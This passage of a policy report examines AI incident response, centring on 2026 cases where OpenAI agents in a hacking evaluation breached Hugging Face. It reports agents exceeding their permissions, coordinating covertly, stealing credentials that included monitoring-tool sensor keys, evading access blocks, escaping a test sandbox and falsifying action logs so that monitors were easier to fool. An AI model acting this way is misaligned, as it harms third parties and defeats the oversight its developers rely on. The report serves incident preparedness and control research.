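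Companies have a different reason to spend too little: much of the loss falls on other people. Suppose an accident would cost society $100 billion but the company responsible only $10 billion, perhaps because it would go bankrupt. In the nuclear example, the companies' break-even chance would then be 0.0024, ten times society's. If the true chance lay between the two, the centres would be worth having, but the companies would lose money by paying for them. Pooling equipment lowers each company's cost but leaves this gap. Governments can also spend too little for the same reason when the damage would cross a border.

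### Ways to pay

| Method | Who pays | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | Everyone who carries out the risky activity | Provides steady income outside the annual budget | A flat charge doesn't reward safer operators |
| Licence condition | Companies that want permission to operate | A company that refuses has to stop work | Companies may buy the cheapest arrangement that qualifies |
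| Insurance | Companies, through premiums | Insurers can charge less for tested readiness | Insurers count only the losses they cover |
| Public budget | Taxpayers | Covers accidents with no identifiable or solvent owner | Voters may not notice cuts, and free protection can encourage risk |

Insurance is attractive in theory because an insurer has its own money at stake and can inspect the equipment. But suppose its policy covers only $1 billion of a $100 billion loss. With a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident and R at 0.5, a response capacity would save society $50 million a year but the insurer at most $500,000. The insurer would therefore pay for very little of the capacity society needs, unless the law required much higher cover.

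For dangerous work by a small number of known companies, a licence condition is usually the strongest choice. It makes the companies that create the risk pay and lets the regulator demand drills as well as proof of a contract. Deepwater drilling permits in the Gulf of Mexico work this way. The US nuclear centres combine a similar duty with something close to a levy. SAFER has contracts with every company that operates a US reactor, according to *National SAFER Response Centers*. The companies pay equal shares per reactor, which is simple to agree on but means that a plant on a flood plain pays no more than one on high ground.

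Public money makes more sense when the state creates the risk, as navies do with submarines, or when nobody can predict who will cause the accident. Governments can still recover some of the cost from people who choose to take the risk. For example, a charge on new homes that rose with the fire hazard would make builders consider the cost of protecting those homes.

Timing also affects whether funding lasts. In late 2006, the year after Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding, according to surveys that Healy and Malhotra cite. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but not enough to explain the whole drop. A government that responds to a disaster with a single grant will probably have to ask for more money after public interest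 has faded. It would do better to pass a law in the months after the disaster that requires someone to keep paying.

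## How AI developers responded to the incidents of 2026

In 2026, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, had to respond to accidents of their own, in which AI agents under evaluation reached outside systems without authorisation. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and looking things up. Responders can stop an agent from a keyboard, so they don't have to travel to the accident, but they have to notice it, and someone with authority has to decide to act.

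The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. From 11 to 13 July, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws.

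OpenAI gives dates, and often times, for its response in its August 2026 technical report on the incident. The delays below come from those dates and times. All times are in UTC.

| From | To | Delay | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team sees warning signs, about 26 May | First security alarm, 27 June | About 32 days | Communication inside OpenAI |
| First security alarm, 27 June | Affected service taken offline, 5 July | 8 days | Decision to stop |
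| Agents regain internet access, 00:06 on 8 July | Alarm that starts the response, 12:03 on 19 July | 11 days 12 hours | Detection |
| Alarm, 12:03 on 19 July | Responders begin stopping the runs, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes | Decision, mobilisation and first action |
| First runs stopped, 19 July | Last known version of the model family shut down, 29 July | 10 days | Completing the action |
| Hugging Face discloses the breach, 16 July | The two companies connect their investigations, 20 July | 4 days | Communication between companies |
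| Connection made, 20 July | OpenAI's public disclosure, 21 July | 1 day | Notification |

### Warnings before the breach

Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet against the rules of their task. It also saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left each other requests and information. In early July, the managers responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the board or why it mattered.

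OpenAI later said that unwanted behaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising it may take specialists from several teams. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI considered the breach a failure of alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend) as much as of security. A researcher who sees an agent cheating may think of it as a training problem and not call the security team.

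On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Detection and mobilisation had both worked, but the response ended with that decision. Hacking tests are meant to produce suspicious activity, so staff may have taken the alarm as a sign that the test was going normally.

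The staff on 27 June had little to lose by pausing the run while they investigated. Suppose, with invented figures, that a needless stop wastes $500,000 of computing and staff time, and that a breach of another company costs $50 million. If stopping would prevent the breach, it is worth doing whenever the chance of one is above 1%. Most emergency decisions carry greater risks than stopping a computer run. An officer in charge of a mine rescue, for example, may put lives at risk whichever way they decide.

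The run continued for another week, until the agents' activity overloaded an internal service, which failed late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator access to the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. OpenAI also blocked the flaws it had found, and it resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

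The agents were back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuilt service went online. The restart was therefore probably a more harmful mistake than the advice of 27 June. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs launched after the restart, so stopping the June run would not have prevented the attack unless it had also led to a fuller investigation. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. It repaired that service quickly, but its managers had not understood that the agents were working together, a problem no software repair would have fixed.

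### The alarm of 19 July

If the breach of Hugging Face was the main harm, OpenAI had about 76 hours to prevent it, from when the agents regained internet access on 8 July until they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July. The alarm came more than eight days after that extraction, so even an immediate response would have been too late to prevent the breach. Detection took up 98% of the time between the agents regaining internet access and the first run being stopped.

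A later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alarm, and nothing at first suggested that it was related to the Hugging Face intrusion. The five and a half hours before responders began stopping the runs gave the later intrusion time to progress. Agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43 and created an administrator account at 16:48.

The secrets included credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool, which had raised the alarm. An intruder with such credentials might be able to stop the tool from detecting the intrusion.

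The timing of the alarms may explain part of the delay. Those of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, and the last came at about 5am in San Francisco, where OpenAI is headquartered.

Responders worked quickly once they started. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. That day OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running at all. Shutting down the models took longer. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model. Staff then found one more version of a model from the same family, which had seen little use, and shut it down on 29 July. To stop a model everywhere, responders need a complete list of where it is running. France's nuclear rapid action force had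 a similar problem when its readiness software left out the fuel containers.

### What Hugging Face did

Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently, also after a delay. Several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own report by the IT company noze. But the signals received too low a priority, and nobody combined them while the attack was under way.

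The company cut the agents' network access on Monday 13 July. Their last recorded action was at 14:14, about 58 hours after they first extracted confidential data. They had downloaded Hugging Face's source code at 00:50 that morning, so cutting them off on Sunday evening would have prevented at least that loss. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a change meant to prevent such delays, under which a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

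Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to the police. It published its account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its customers use.

Hugging Face's investigators used AI models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models they tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

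Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check such a model before an incident. In emergency planning for reactors and wells, this is called pre-positioning. Hugging Face could improvise because it works with downloadable models every day. A hospital or a small software company might need much longer to find a suitable model and the hardware to run it. OpenAI responded to the problem by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work.

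### Connecting the two investigations

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. It contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July because its own investigation had found Hugging Face credentials that needed to be revoked. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights Hugging Face's reply that it had already revoked credentials on OpenAI's list because the attacker had used them. OpenAI then realised that its own agents were the attacker.

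Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its evidence. If it had the address by 17 July, asking OpenAI about it then could have connected the investigations three days earlier. The agents had already lost access to Hugging Face by then, but OpenAI might have stopped its runs before 19 July, when agents took over more of OpenAI's own systems. A victim who finds another company's address in an attack may hesitate to ask about it, since attackers often work through machines they have taken over.

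### What the independent investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour, and they spent six days at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. If staff waited until the next morning to look at an alarm, the problem could have changed greatly by then.

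Luck seems to have helped limit the damage. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously. The investigators could not determine why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. The eleven agents they ranked as the most important coordinators had all stopped by early that morning. Consistent with this, the recorded actions in noze's summary fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Hugging Face therefore shut out an attack that had already weakened, and might have fared worse against the full group.

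A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would probably have raised an alarm. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, and many agents wrote plainly that they were looking for ways to cheat. The agents did little to disguise this reasoning, but they tried much harder to falsify the record of their actions, so a monitor that saw only that record would have been easier to fool. About 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful falsifications.

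Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident or whether its planned remedies would work. They also relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts, and found that those models made mistakes. Hugging Face's evidence supports the dates of the breach, but the account of OpenAI's alarms and decisions comes only from OpenAI. More may become public through legal action. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and Axios reports that other states asked the company to preserve internal documents.

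### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI restricted internet access from its research systems, which is prevention. Its changes to the response address the failures of May to July fairly directly:

- Automated monitors now read the reasoning and actions of agents in many more training runs and evaluations. OpenAI wants them to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying.
- The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment themselves.
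- If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.
- A new procedure for misbehaving models will define which signs staff must report upwards, including unauthorised communication between agents. It will also settle who may pause work, isolate systems, arrange for affected parties to hear about it, and approve a restart.

The rule about pausing is the most important of these because it reverses the default. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, a run should stop unless somebody can show that the alarm is false. If the rule had covered the alarm of 19 July and staff had followed it, they would have paused the runs at about 12:33, two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

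OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. Even at the pace of 19 July, a day's warning would have left enough time to stop them. But OpenAI made this claim after the event, when it knew what to look for, and an early warning helps only if people act on it. Staff who expect suspicious activity during a hacking test could still dismiss a real alarm as false within the 30 minutes.

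Parts of the plan were also unfinished in August. OpenAI was still developing tools to stop every run of a given type across the company and a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page. Until those exist, the response depends on someone answering the page and finding every run that needs to be stopped.

### Telling the people affected

OpenAI told the public within about a day of learning that its agents had breached Hugging Face. The Record noted that this was five days after Hugging Face's own disclosure, but for most of that time OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) added on 28 July that its agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners directly.

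A case in Australia appears to have gone more slowly. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates it to 18 June. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine reportedly got around repeated access blocks and entered non-public areas of a government website for Medicare statistics. Officials said that the agent read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, but that they knew of no access to personal Medicare information.

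OpenAI reportedly learned of this access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. If those dates are right, the government heard 84 days after the access. Detection took at least 44 of those days. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to notify the government, depending on when in August it found out, compared with one day for Hugging Face. OpenAI may have wanted to establish the facts first. In July it was already in contact with the victim, which had published its own account, so staying silent would have been harder. Unless the website's operators had noticed the intrusion themselves, they had no reason during those weeks to look for the files on their server. A short early warning, with details to follow, would have let them start looking.

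Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed its incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The earliest became public three to four months after it happened, but the dates do not show how long Anthropic took to notice it or how long it then took to tell anyone. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic to search its records, in which case it discovered the breaches through that search and not through its alarms. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models broke into real systems during testing.

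In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. This was a much broader stop than OpenAI's in early July, when cyber evaluations resumed within two days. Anthropic's decision shows that a developer's leaders can suspend a whole category of work despite competition, but Anthropic's leaders already had confirmed breaches when they acted. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge an alarm from a single run before anyone outside the company had been harmed.

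## What AI developers and governments keep ready

OpenAI rewrote its response procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Most of what other developers and governments have ready exists only as written plans. The table sorts the arrangements that were public by October 2026.

| Part | What exists | What is missing or unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Safety policies at twelve developers, emergency guidance in China | Published plans for containing a model that evades control |
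| Reporting duty | Deadlines of one to five days for some serious incidents | A limit on how long detection may take |
| Exercise | Scenario discussions at developers, a US government tabletop exercise in 2024 | Published results, a full-scale shutdown drill |
| Team | On-call staff at OpenAI, a national computer emergency team in China | A shared team that could help any developer |
| Tool | Automated monitors, controls that stop agents and block their credentials | Evidence that these work against a model trying to evade them |

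### Plans

Most published plans are frontier safety policies, in which a developer names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it will add when a model reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight other companies had promised a policy under commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul but had not published one.

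These policies mostly cover the period before an accident. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: preparing for and preventing emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. Zhang and colleagues match the core of a safety policy to the first two phases, and write that they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes.

AI developers' safety policies give some people and committees authority over dangerous models. *All the lab's AI safety plans* compares the 2025 versions. Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to the company's leaders and a board committee. At Google DeepMind, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council would review and approve a response plan once a model reached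 an alert threshold.

Committees like these are suited to deciding whether to release a model, which can take days. They are less useful when an alarm goes off at five on a Sunday morning, as OpenAI's did in San Francisco on 19 July. A policy also needs a clear trigger, so that staff don't have to argue during an accident about whether it applies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that companies still had not clearly defined what would trigger their safeguards.

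Developers can also withdraw a promise to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic cited collective action problems, meaning that one company gains little safety by pausing while its competitors continue. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) described the change as narrowing the conditions for a delay. Anthropic nevertheless suspended some of its riskier work that summer, so a company can stop without having promised to, but outsiders can't rely on it to do so.

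Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safety practices for advanced AI, looked for a containment plan, which is similar to an emergency procedure. According to Inc. Russia, staff would activate the plan when they detected a model trying to evade control. It would set out which permissions to revoke, who could keep working with the model and on what terms, and when to shut it down completely.

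Guidelight scored Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI on six practices, using only public material. OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, according to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026). The company had repeatedly stopped work after incidents and described what it would do before restarting, but Guidelight could not find a formal public plan for future incidents. Anthropic and Meta came last.

A low score is weak evidence that a company has no plan. OpenAI said it has, and has used, a process for restricting a model's permissions, pausing its work or taking it offline. Google said the scores did not reflect all its safety measures, but did not say whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to comment. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, told reporters that companies have a legal reason to say little, because customers could sue for false advertising if a company broke a specific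 public promise.

Keeping a plan secret still prevents outsiders from finding its faults. EDF did not have to publish everything for French inspectors to discover that its nuclear rapid action force had no fuel containers, because the inspectors could read the force's records and visit its bases.

Organisations that use AI can start from a general guide, such as the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry document for people who defend computer systems. With such a guide, a hospital or bank can avoid writing its procedures from scratch, but it still has to adapt them and find the staff.

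### Reporting duties and deadlines

Lawmakers have concentrated on making developers report incidents. Zhang and colleagues give the main deadlines:

| Rule | Kind of incident | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Voluntary, issued July 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Voluntary, issued July 2025 |
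| California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |

The EU code sets further deadlines for other harms. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the Act by following the code or in some other way.

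These rules cover different events, and the field has no common definition of an AI incident. *Responding to AI Incidents* (2026), a set of slides from the law firm Mayer Brown, quotes a 2025 industry guide that found no widely accepted definition. The lack of a definition also matters inside a company. The OpenAI team that saw agents breaking their rules in May did not get that information to the managers who handle incidents.

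Reporting deadlines would probably not have sped up disclosure when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. California's 24-hour rule probably would not have applied, because the agents took code and credentials and put nobody's life in immediate danger. The EU's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day limit, fits better. But OpenAI went public about a day after learning that its agents were responsible, so a five-day limit counted from that point would have made no difference.

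A similar limit could have helped in Australia, where OpenAI reportedly took at least 10 days to tell the government about the Medicare website. But a deadline that starts when the developer finds out would not have shortened the weeks that passed before OpenAI knew.

Besides reports, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, as Inc. Russia notes. Developers must also follow that framework. New York will soon have similar requirements under the nearly identical RAISE Act. None of the duties that Zhang and colleagues describe in the EU, California or New York requires developers to keep a response team on call, hold a drill or pass a test of their plan. The EU code sets "trigger points" for further evaluations, but those evaluations test the model rather than the response plan.

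The penalties are also light compared with those in other industries. SB 53 caps them at $1 million, and the RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for repeated violations. By contrast, an oil company without access to a capping stack cannot get a permit to drill in the deepwater Gulf of Mexico, and a US nuclear plant can ultimately lose permission to run if the surrounding counties keep failing their exercises.

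Zhang and colleagues expect fast reports to let a state respond quickly. A state can warn hospitals, utilities and other possible victims, but it is much less able to stop the accident itself, because the model runs on computers that the developer controls. The US government was in the same position at the Macondo well, where its regulators said they would have to hire an oil company.

### Exercises

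Axios reported on 9 October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately "gaming out" what would follow a catastrophic AI event. The story, which Ya Libnan reprinted as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), says the executives think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

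AI companies' planning for a disaster is largely about the public and political revolt that would follow. Axios writes that it involves looking for worst-case scenarios but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies can influence the laws passed afterwards. This may be sensible for a company that expects to face hearings, but it doesn't test whether staff could find and stop a group of AI agents within an hour.

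An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company holds "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

OpenAI's description most closely matches a tabletop exercise. Its teams may also rehearse in real time, but the statement gives no frequency, participants or findings. A discussion can reveal confusion about who may stop a model, but it is unlikely to reveal a forgotten version that is still running, like the one OpenAI shut down on 29 July. To find such a version in advance, staff would have to try to shut down a whole model family and check what was still running.

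In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held a tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with other agencies and companies. Its scenarios are probably out of date, because the agents of 2026 can do far more without human help than the models of 2024 could.

### Tools for detecting and stopping a model

Developers have invested more visibly in tools. OpenAI's new monitors, for example, page staff when they detect something worrying. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the company wants severe alerts to eventually shut systems down automatically.

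Anthropic also uses AI to watch for sabotage, and it has been unusually frank about its test results. Its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, describes a test in which the monitor was shown 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitor caught 8 of them every time, missed 20 every time and caught the other 12 in some trials. Anthropic's headline figure of 50% counts an attack as caught if the monitor caught it at least once in ten trials. In a single trial, the monitor would have caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks on average.

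Anthropic made these attacks for the test, so ordinary misbehaviour might be easier or harder to spot. Anthropic may have improved the monitor since. The evaluation organisation METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system. It found several previously unknown weaknesses, which is the purpose of a proof test, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. The results show that a developer could not yet rely on this monitor alone to start a response.

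Shutting a model down is also harder than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. Axios points out that a powerful system runs on many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop it. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a tool that can halt one request, one agent or a customer's entire account and then block the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the shutdown works even if the agent tries to evade it, but a seller's claim is weaker evidence than an outside test. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a start-up that had to pause testing after a kill switch failed to stop an agent.

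None of these tools can recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because its developer cannot find the copies or turn them off. Chinese developers have increasingly promoted such models, and Hugging Face benefited from one in July when its investigators could not use the commercial alternatives. The response to an accident involving a downloaded model would have to come from whoever runs the computers or from the organisations under attack.

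### Who could help from outside

A developer in trouble can ask its competitors for information. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have agreed to share information about risks and safety, according to Zhang and colleagues. Sharing could help a company recognise an attack that another has already seen. The oil consortia go further, since their members share equipment and, in HWCG's case, must lend experts.

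The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, including Chinese ones. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of the institute's testing environment. Testers who have seen a model do this could advise responders, but their regular work is evaluation, so a government would have to arrange for them to be on call at night and at weekends.

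Some developers also voluntarily let the US government test their models before release, so officials get to know those models in advance, much as the US nuclear equipment centres learn each plant's roads and connections before an accident. But the White House is not publishing its framework for evaluating frontier AI (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Fortune reported that large developers had met officials to clear up the confusion (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). State agencies and smaller companies cannot easily prepare to work with a procedure they have not read.

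### China's emergency system

China has done the most to fit AI into its existing emergency management. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor and prevent. In September 2025, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued an emergency response guide for companies that provide generative AI.

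China's emergency-response guide for AI services follows the four phases of the country's emergency law. It sorts incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) explains that the guide ranks severity by the importance of the service and data, the business losses and the harm to society. The draft had four levels, from "general" to "particularly severe", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide to generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. Agreeing on levels beforehand can shorten the time needed to decide on a response if each level has its own, but it may save little time if a company first has to debate which level applies.

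Chinese authorities had a modest test of this system in early 2026, when an AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, warned that the agent could misunderstand its user and delete emails or important business data. Regulators restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor their agents and shut down any that behaved abnormally. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, this was far from a catastrophe. The episode showed that an existing team could issue warnings about a risky product, which is easier than stopping an attack in progress.

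In May 2026, China's cyberspace regulator and two other government bodies issued rules that require developers of AI agents to improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour, The Standard reports. Of the rules described here, these come closest to a legal duty to maintain response capacity. However, "improve" is vague, and a company could comply by making a small change. China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which might define the requirement more precisely.

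Most of China's older AI rules deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues consider the country's preparations for an AI catastrophe underdeveloped, despite official concern. That concern has grown. In its latest safety framework, released in September 2026, the government warned of AI development accelerating itself beyond human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

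### The White House accord and the US-China channel

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord on advanced AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The auditor could help if the companies let it check their response plans and watch a drill, much as an outside consultant audits the US nuclear equipment centres each year. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

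Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the US had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

The channel could matter most if AI agents from one country broke into systems in the other. After the breach in July, Hugging Face did not know for a week that the intruders belonged to an American company running a test. A Chinese bank or power company in the same position might suspect the US government, and a prompt explanation could prevent a dangerous reaction. The US government could give one only if the developer knew what its agents had done and told the government. Submarine rescue has a similar contact point in ISMERLO, but the navies that use it also have rescue vehicles to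 send.

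## Should frontier AI developers keep a standing response capacity?

Frontier AI developers already have engineers and security staff on call. A standing response capacity would give some of these employees the authority, tools and practice to stop the company's own models at any hour. The amount of harm this could prevent varies greatly by type of AI incident.

### What it would consist of

The capacity would have six parts:

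- a team on call day and night, with written authority to stop any workload (a job running on the company's computers);
- a rehearsed shutdown, in which staff stop every copy of a model and then check whether any is still running;
- a rehearsed way to revoke the passwords and keys that agents may have copied;
- logs that the system copies, as it writes them, to storage the agents can't reach;
- computing reserved for investigation, with a suitable AI model already installed and checked;
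- up-to-date contacts at cloud providers, likely victims and governments.

Most of a standing response capacity is staff time and preparation. A week has 168 hours, so a developer needs at least five people to keep one post staffed around the clock, allowing for leave and illness. It can save money by letting staff sleep at home, provided they can act from a laptop within minutes of being paged.

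Staff need to practice revoking credentials because revoking a key also cuts off every legitimate program that uses it. Staff who have never done it may hesitate, or may shut down the tools they need for the response. Responders also need their own accounts and a separate way to talk to each other. Otherwise, agents that have obtained credentials, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, might be able to monitor the response.

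The team should also be able to refuse a restart. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides a response into containment, which stops the incident, and neutralisation, which removes its cause. If people lift containment before neutralising the threat, they face the same threat again. OpenAI did roughly this when it resumed its cyber evaluations in early July.

### The case for keeping one

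A year before the breach of Hugging Face, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warned in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that there was no clear threshold at which losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. In the report, written for the American research institute RAND, they advised developers to write well-defined escalation protocols, or rules about whom to tell and who decides as a problem grows. They also called for regular training exercises and rapid, flexible containment measures. Containment may fail, they wrote, if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

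OpenAI's failures to pass on the warning in May 2026 and to pause the run in June support this advice. The incident also gives some idea of how fast a "rapid" response would have to be, since on 19 July a team would have had less than three hours after the alarm to protect the company's stored secrets.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) focuses more on what happens between organisations. A developer that keeps a response team pays for the team and for any work it stops, but much of the benefit goes to banks, hospitals and other developers, so each company has a reason to free ride.

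Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments with games modelled on climate change, in which players had to jointly contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions fell sharply, even among players who wanted to cooperate. He thinks AI developers are in a similar position, because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable and can't tell how their rivals would respond to an accident.

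Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, which would work in four steps:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a set of emergency scenarios.
2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan for every relevant scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
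4. The panel revises the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

In one possible scenario, an agent copies a model to machines rented from a cloud provider. The developer plans to telephone the provider and have the machines disconnected within an hour, but the provider plans to wait for a court order. Each plan looks reasonable by itself, but reading them together shows that the response would fail. The two companies can then resolve the conflict in a contract before an accident happens.

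Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file what the sociologist Lee Clarke called fantasy documents, detailed plans that they can't or don't intend to carry out. As a safeguard, he suggests that companies post a bond and lose it if they fail to act when their own trigger is met. Drills would test the plans more directly, and even the simplest version of the registry would include regular tabletop exercises, which could reveal the conflict over the court order.

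There is also an argument for acting before a worse accident. Chatham House (2026), a British policy institute, notes that lasting systems of governance rarely come from foresight, citing the nuclear safety rules that followed Chernobyl. The oil consortia and the US nuclear equipment centres also followed disasters. Chatham House expects that improvising entirely from scratch in an AI crisis would take too long, but it was writing about commitments between states, which take much longer to arrange than stopping a computer run.

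In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) thinks damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of the world. If he is right, an AI response team would have an advantage over a submarine rescue team, because frequent small incidents would keep it in practice and reveal its faults.

### Deciding what counts as an emergency

Critics can object that a team can't respond to an emergency nobody has defined. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that "loss of control" appears in California law and the EU's code of practice, but policymakers have no shared, practical understanding of what the term means.

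The disagreement affects how real cases are classified. Gruetzemacher's definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face probably don't meet it, since OpenAI began stopping their runs within six hours of the alarm. Somani and colleagues use a broader definition, in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous system and the consequences could be catastrophic. The agents clearly meet the first condition, but the second is debatable.

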